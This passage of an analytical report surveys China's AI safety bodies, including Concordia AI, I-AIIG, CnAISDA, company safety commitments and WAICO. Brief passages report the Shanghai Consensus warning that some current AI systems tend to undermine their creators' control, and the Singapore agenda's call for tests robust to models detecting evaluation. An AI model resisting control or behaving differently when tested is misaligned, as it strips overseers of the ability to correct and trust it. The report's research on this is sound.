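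Its main technical product is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives models a risk index for each type of danger and tracks the results over time. The platform's first report, in late 2025, covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The highest index recorded rose in all four areas over the previous year, with increases ranging from 17% for chemical risks to 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The report found consistently low risk in OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, while DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models had early spikes in some areas. Readers can therefore learn more about particular developers from this small organization than from most of CAICT's published scores.

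Version 2.0, released in July 2026, added harmful manipulation and covered more than 80 models from 16 companies, according to Xinhua's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026). In May, Concordia AI had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. These results make CAICT's medium-low ranking for loss of control seem less reassuring than it did in November 2025, although a risk index measures test performance, not the probability of a disaster.

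Concordia AI has also published *State of AI Safety in China* every year since 2023. The 2024 edition counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety. By mid-2026, Concordia AI's database showed 50 to 60 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The count shows that the field is growing fast, but it doesn't measure the quality of the papers.

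I-AIIG has closer ties to Concordia AI than to the other three. Xue spoke at Concordia AI's WAIC forum in 2024 and called for more funding for safety research, self-regulation by industry and cooperation between technical experts across borders. He spoke again in July 2026, along with Zhou Bowen and Yoshua Bengio. In February 2026, the two organizations, CISS and three Western institutions organized a track 2 workshop on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference, on preparing for and managing crises caused by advanced AI. I-AIIG and CISS brought experience in diplomacy, and Concordia AI could bring knowledge of the models. This was a single workshop, and no joint research appears to have come out of it so far.

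### What is left for I-AIIG

On the technical side, the division in the 2024 study still holds. The people at Tsinghua who test models work outside I-AIIG. At the July dialogue, Andrew Yao described his team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier AI. He directs Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and chairs I-AIIG's academic committee, so the policy scholars have ready access to expert advice. A foreign safety institute that wanted to compare testing methods should approach Yao's institute.

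More institutions now work on international cooperation. In 2024 the study found few examples at Shanghai AI Lab. Long and Wang (2026) report in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* that two years later the lab ran WAIC's science forum, where Bengio spoke by video and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge University suggested removing the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from training data. If countries start to recognize each other's test results, as Zhou wants, negotiators will need people who can explain how a test works and why anyone should trust it. Shanghai AI Lab has already used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI safety institute, which gives it a practical head start.

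I-AIIG is better placed to work on the rules around testing. According to ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan has said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. China needs proposals for when a test should be compulsory, who should see the results and what should happen when a model fails. Xue has the access to put them to officials, and his colleagues study how other countries have answered the same questions. A detailed plan from I-AIIG would probably help AI testing in China more than another conference would.

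## How do these bodies act together, and does anyone lead?

I-AIIG could propose such a plan, but it could not make the other institutions carry it out. They are linked through CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA has no publicly named director. Tsinghua does most of the visible organizing, which gives it influence over the agenda but no authority over the other members.

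### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and, controversially, invited China. A Chinese vice minister of science and technology attended with a delegation of academics, and China signed a declaration on the possibility of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes there. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the Chinese effort to set up a counterpart back to that summit.

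Little happened in public for some months. Then, at BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists said in response to remarks by Max Tegmark that they would like China to have such an institute. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. It did not say which risks it meant, but some observers took the decision as a sign that a national institute was coming.

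Several groups then tried to become that institute. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a UN speech in September, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. Beijing-AISI, which he directs, started the same month. A group with a similar name had started in Shanghai in July. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, also mentions a September 2024 website with the exact Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted.

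The name on Zeng's slide is the literal translation of that Chinese name, so his proposal may have been an early version of CnAISDA. But neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group became a founding member. CnAISDA's website lists Zeng as an expert, and his employer, CASIA, is a founder.

In November 2024, while the Chinese groups were still competing, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten initial members, though individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. Observers who spoke privately to DigiChina guessed that Chinese bureaucracy had been slow, that the organizers had wanted only like-minded governments, or that Chinese officials had feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute that nobody then invited.

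CnAISDA finally appeared on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. I-AIIG organized the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a state-backed laboratory led by Andrew Yao. Xue chaired it and told the audience that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Duncan Cass-Beggs, a Canadian governance expert, argued that managing extreme risks such as loss of control depends on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology. His argument is a good reason to give China a place among the institutes.

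The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris made the UN the central platform for discussing AI governance and gave safety institutes a supporting role. It also called for early warning thresholds for systems that could threaten humanity, but the event's theme was progress in AI technology and its applications. CnAISDA's name has a similar double emphasis, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese, perhaps because foreign and domestic audiences have different priorities.

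### The eight founders

CnAISDA's founding members are:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- CASIA
- BAAI
- Shanghai AI Lab
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under the industry ministry

I-AIIG and CISS take part through Tsinghua and are not founders themselves. All eight founders are universities, state research bodies or government think tanks. Concordia AI is not one of them, and as a social enterprise it would have been unusual in that group.

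CCID is the most surprising member because it had done little international work on AI. It serves government and industry, and coordinates more than 20 organizations, including the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, or represent industrial development alongside the members who care most about safety.

The network spared the government from choosing among several institutions that had a reasonable claim to be China's safety institute. Choosing one would have disappointed the others and might have made them less willing to help. Canada, France and India had also divided the job among existing organizations. A loose network also leaves Beijing free to give real regulatory powers to another body later.

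The disadvantage is that nobody has a clear duty to do the work. In October 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers. By comparison, Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

CnAISDA has some official support. Fu Ying wrote in February 2025 that the government had backed its creation. Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, became the first official to confirm this publicly, at WAIC that July. It is still unclear which department, if any, supervises the network.

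### Does Tsinghua lead?

CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and Tsinghua is well represented among its experts. This is good evidence that the university is its administrative base, so a foreign institute should contact CnAISDA there first. This evidence does not show that Tsinghua can give orders to the other founders. CAICT answers to the industry ministry, and Shanghai AI Lab has its own state backing and far more technical capacity than I-AIIG.

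The contact details also do not show which part of Tsinghua is in charge. The website initially named ten experts but gave none of them a role. Xue's part in the Paris launch is better evidence of I-AIIG's importance than the telephone number. Yao may matter just as much, since he leads both the Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which connects him to two of the eight founders. Fu has been CnAISDA's main public champion, but the website did not mention her in June 2025.

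CnAISDA's first large event in China, at WAIC in July 2025, involved more of its members. The heads of CAICT and CCID spoke, along with Yao, Xue and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, this was the conference's first main session to focus on AI safety.

CnAISDA's closed-door workshop on 18 July 2026 was much more of a Tsinghua event. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes: I-AIIG, CISS and Yao's computer science institute. The fourth was the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a state think tank that is not one of CnAISDA's founders. The workshop covered frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, India and other countries, as well as embassy officials.

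Yao opened the workshop by naming three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. He said that countries would build trust through open methods and evaluations that others can reproduce. The talks that followed matched each institution's other work. Xue spoke about countries, Xu Jia about organizations, and Xu Wei, deputy director of Yao's institute, about safety benchmarks.

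I-AIIG names no speakers from CAICT, BAAI or CASIA, although some of their staff may have attended. It reports that participants discussed the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, which may mean that CnAISDA's members were still working out its purpose 17 months after it was founded. I-AIIG mentions no joint test, standard or agreement resulting from the evening.

### The company commitments

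CnAISDA's most concrete product is a set of voluntary safety commitments it took over from the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. On 24 December 2024 the Alliance announced that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, had endorsed them. The companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their software and hardware, be more transparent, and do research on frontier safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that CAICT asked the companies to explain by mid-March 2025 how they were keeping these promises, and pointed them to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

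CAICT and the alliance reissued the commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025. They left the first five unchanged. They broadened the sixth to cover the abuse of AI in high-risk situations, but removed its mention of agents and robots. They also added a seventh, which calls for companies to take part in international discussions of AI safety. CAICT also published short summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to reveal much about any one company.

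Accounts conflict over who signed the second version. Concordia AI found five new companies, including ZTE and Vivo, listed alongside the original 17, which would include DeepSeek. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The accounts may differ because the list carried over the earlier names.

AI Frontiers also reports that no Chinese company had fulfilled the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu signed them at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. This is a bad sign for the Chinese commitments, but it does not prove that companies have broken them. Signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to define the level of risk at which they would act, so outsiders can check whether a company has published that threshold. The Chinese commitments put less weight on such thresholds, so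 companies can meet them more easily and outsiders have more difficulty checking whether they have.

CAICT did most of the practical work on the commitments before and after the reissue. CnAISDA gave them a more prominent national platform but has no evident way to punish a company that ignores them.

### Cooperation without CnAISDA

Many of the same people also work together on projects independent of CnAISDA. Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, produced a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus. Its signatories included Yao, Xue, Fu, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI chief executive Brian Tse, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked developers to provide evidence that their systems are safe, and governments to agree on verifiable limits on AI behavior. They also warned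 that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, whereas earlier statements had mostly described future dangers.

Xue was also the lead drafter of a July 2024 paper published by Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The paper described AI safety as a global public good, meaning something that benefits every country and that no country can provide alone. Singer and colleagues credit it to "several Chinese institutions" without naming the other partners, so the paper shows that Xue could lead a joint project, but not that any particular peer of I-AIIG worked on it.

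The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Bengio, involved other Chinese experts. Zeng sat on the advisory panel of the first edition, published in January 2025. Zhang Ya-Qin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The second edition came out in February 2026. It is the largest international collaboration on AI safety so far, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026).

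The broadest recent example is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda that grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its steering committee includes Xue, Yao, Zhang, Tse and Shanghai AI Lab's Zhou Bowen. Researchers from CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab contributed, as did staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. The agenda calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and for ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems. It also calls for more research on helping society withstand misuse, because prevention often fails.

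All the contributors took part as individuals, so the agenda does not bind their employers. Still, it is awkward for CnAISDA, which was created to work with foreign safety institutes, that Chinese researchers could work with those institutes' staff without using its name. Yao is listed as a representative of the Qi Zhi Institute, and no one is listed as a representative of CnAISDA. Concordia AI, which is outside the network, supplied one of the three lead writers and part of the secretariat.

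Before the February 2026 workshop in Munich, Concordia AI, I-AIIG and CISS had already held one on much the same subject in Shanghai in July 2025, with the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford institutes. The Shanghai workshop covered early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Two workshops together are better evidence of cooperation than speaking at the same conference, though neither is known to have led to joint research.

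### Representation abroad or safety work at home?

So far, CnAISDA looks more like a way for China to join international discussions than the beginning of a system for making Chinese AI safer. It introduced itself in Paris, in English, as China's representative in talks with other institutes. Singer and colleagues thought in 2025 that the government supported it mostly to get a part in those talks, although several of the experts behind it were worried about catastrophic risks.

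The case for the second view has since grown stronger. In his speech at WAIC in July 2026, Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*. She cautions that he may not mean what foreign safety researchers mean by the term. Concordia AI reported that by September, China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and about the misuse of AI in biology.

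Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the conference, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for one Chinese safety institute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, he describes a distributed system in which Shanghai builds tools for evaluating models while Beijing decides which risks matter and develops standards. His correction is useful, but he divides the work between the cities too neatly. He credits Tsinghua with work on safety maturity models, but Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented one at the July workshop. CAICT and Yao's team also design tests in Beijing.

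Triolo acknowledges that there is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can legally demand access to another company's model before release. His co-author Alvin Wang Graylin is more skeptical about the whole system. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information, and he found that developers mostly treated safety as complying with rules. These private conversations around a single conference are weak evidence about policy, but they suggest that the concern in Xi's speech had not yet led to much change inside the companies.

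China's domestic safety work has grown, but mostly outside CnAISDA. For example, the new working group on AI safety standards belongs to TC260. Some CnAISDA members help lead that group or run their own tests, but they would probably have done so without the network.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In September 2025, it seemed CnAISDA might soon lose even its international role. Premier Li Qiang had proposed a global AI cooperation organization at WAIC that July. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance. The regulators could then concentrate on domestic rules while the new organization represented China and its allies abroad.

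The first half of this came true. The founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). But WAICO had not replaced CnAISDA as of late July. CnAISDA held its workshop two days after the signing, and I-AIIG wrote afterwards that CnAISDA would continue to represent China in exchanges with safety institutes around the world.

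Replacing one with the other would also make little sense, because they have different members and different foreign partners. WAICO is an organization of governments. Its work so far is aimed at developing countries, and Xi promised them 5,000 AI training places over five years. No major Western democracy has joined. CnAISDA is a network of research institutions whose natural partners are the safety institutes of countries such as Britain, Japan and Singapore.

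WAICO has far more political support. Xi presented it in person and called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that it was a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance, and that she wanted to see a wider range of countries join before calling it a success. Graylin agrees about the competitive motive but points out that the UN also wants to offer poorer countries training and access to computing power. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status at WAICO and contribute to its technical standards instead of boycotting it.

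If WAICO begins to write safety standards, it could take over some of CnAISDA's work. For now, a foreign safety institute that wants to compare evaluation methods with Chinese researchers has little reason to go to WAICO, because it can contact CnAISDA through Tsinghua or approach one of the laboratories directly.
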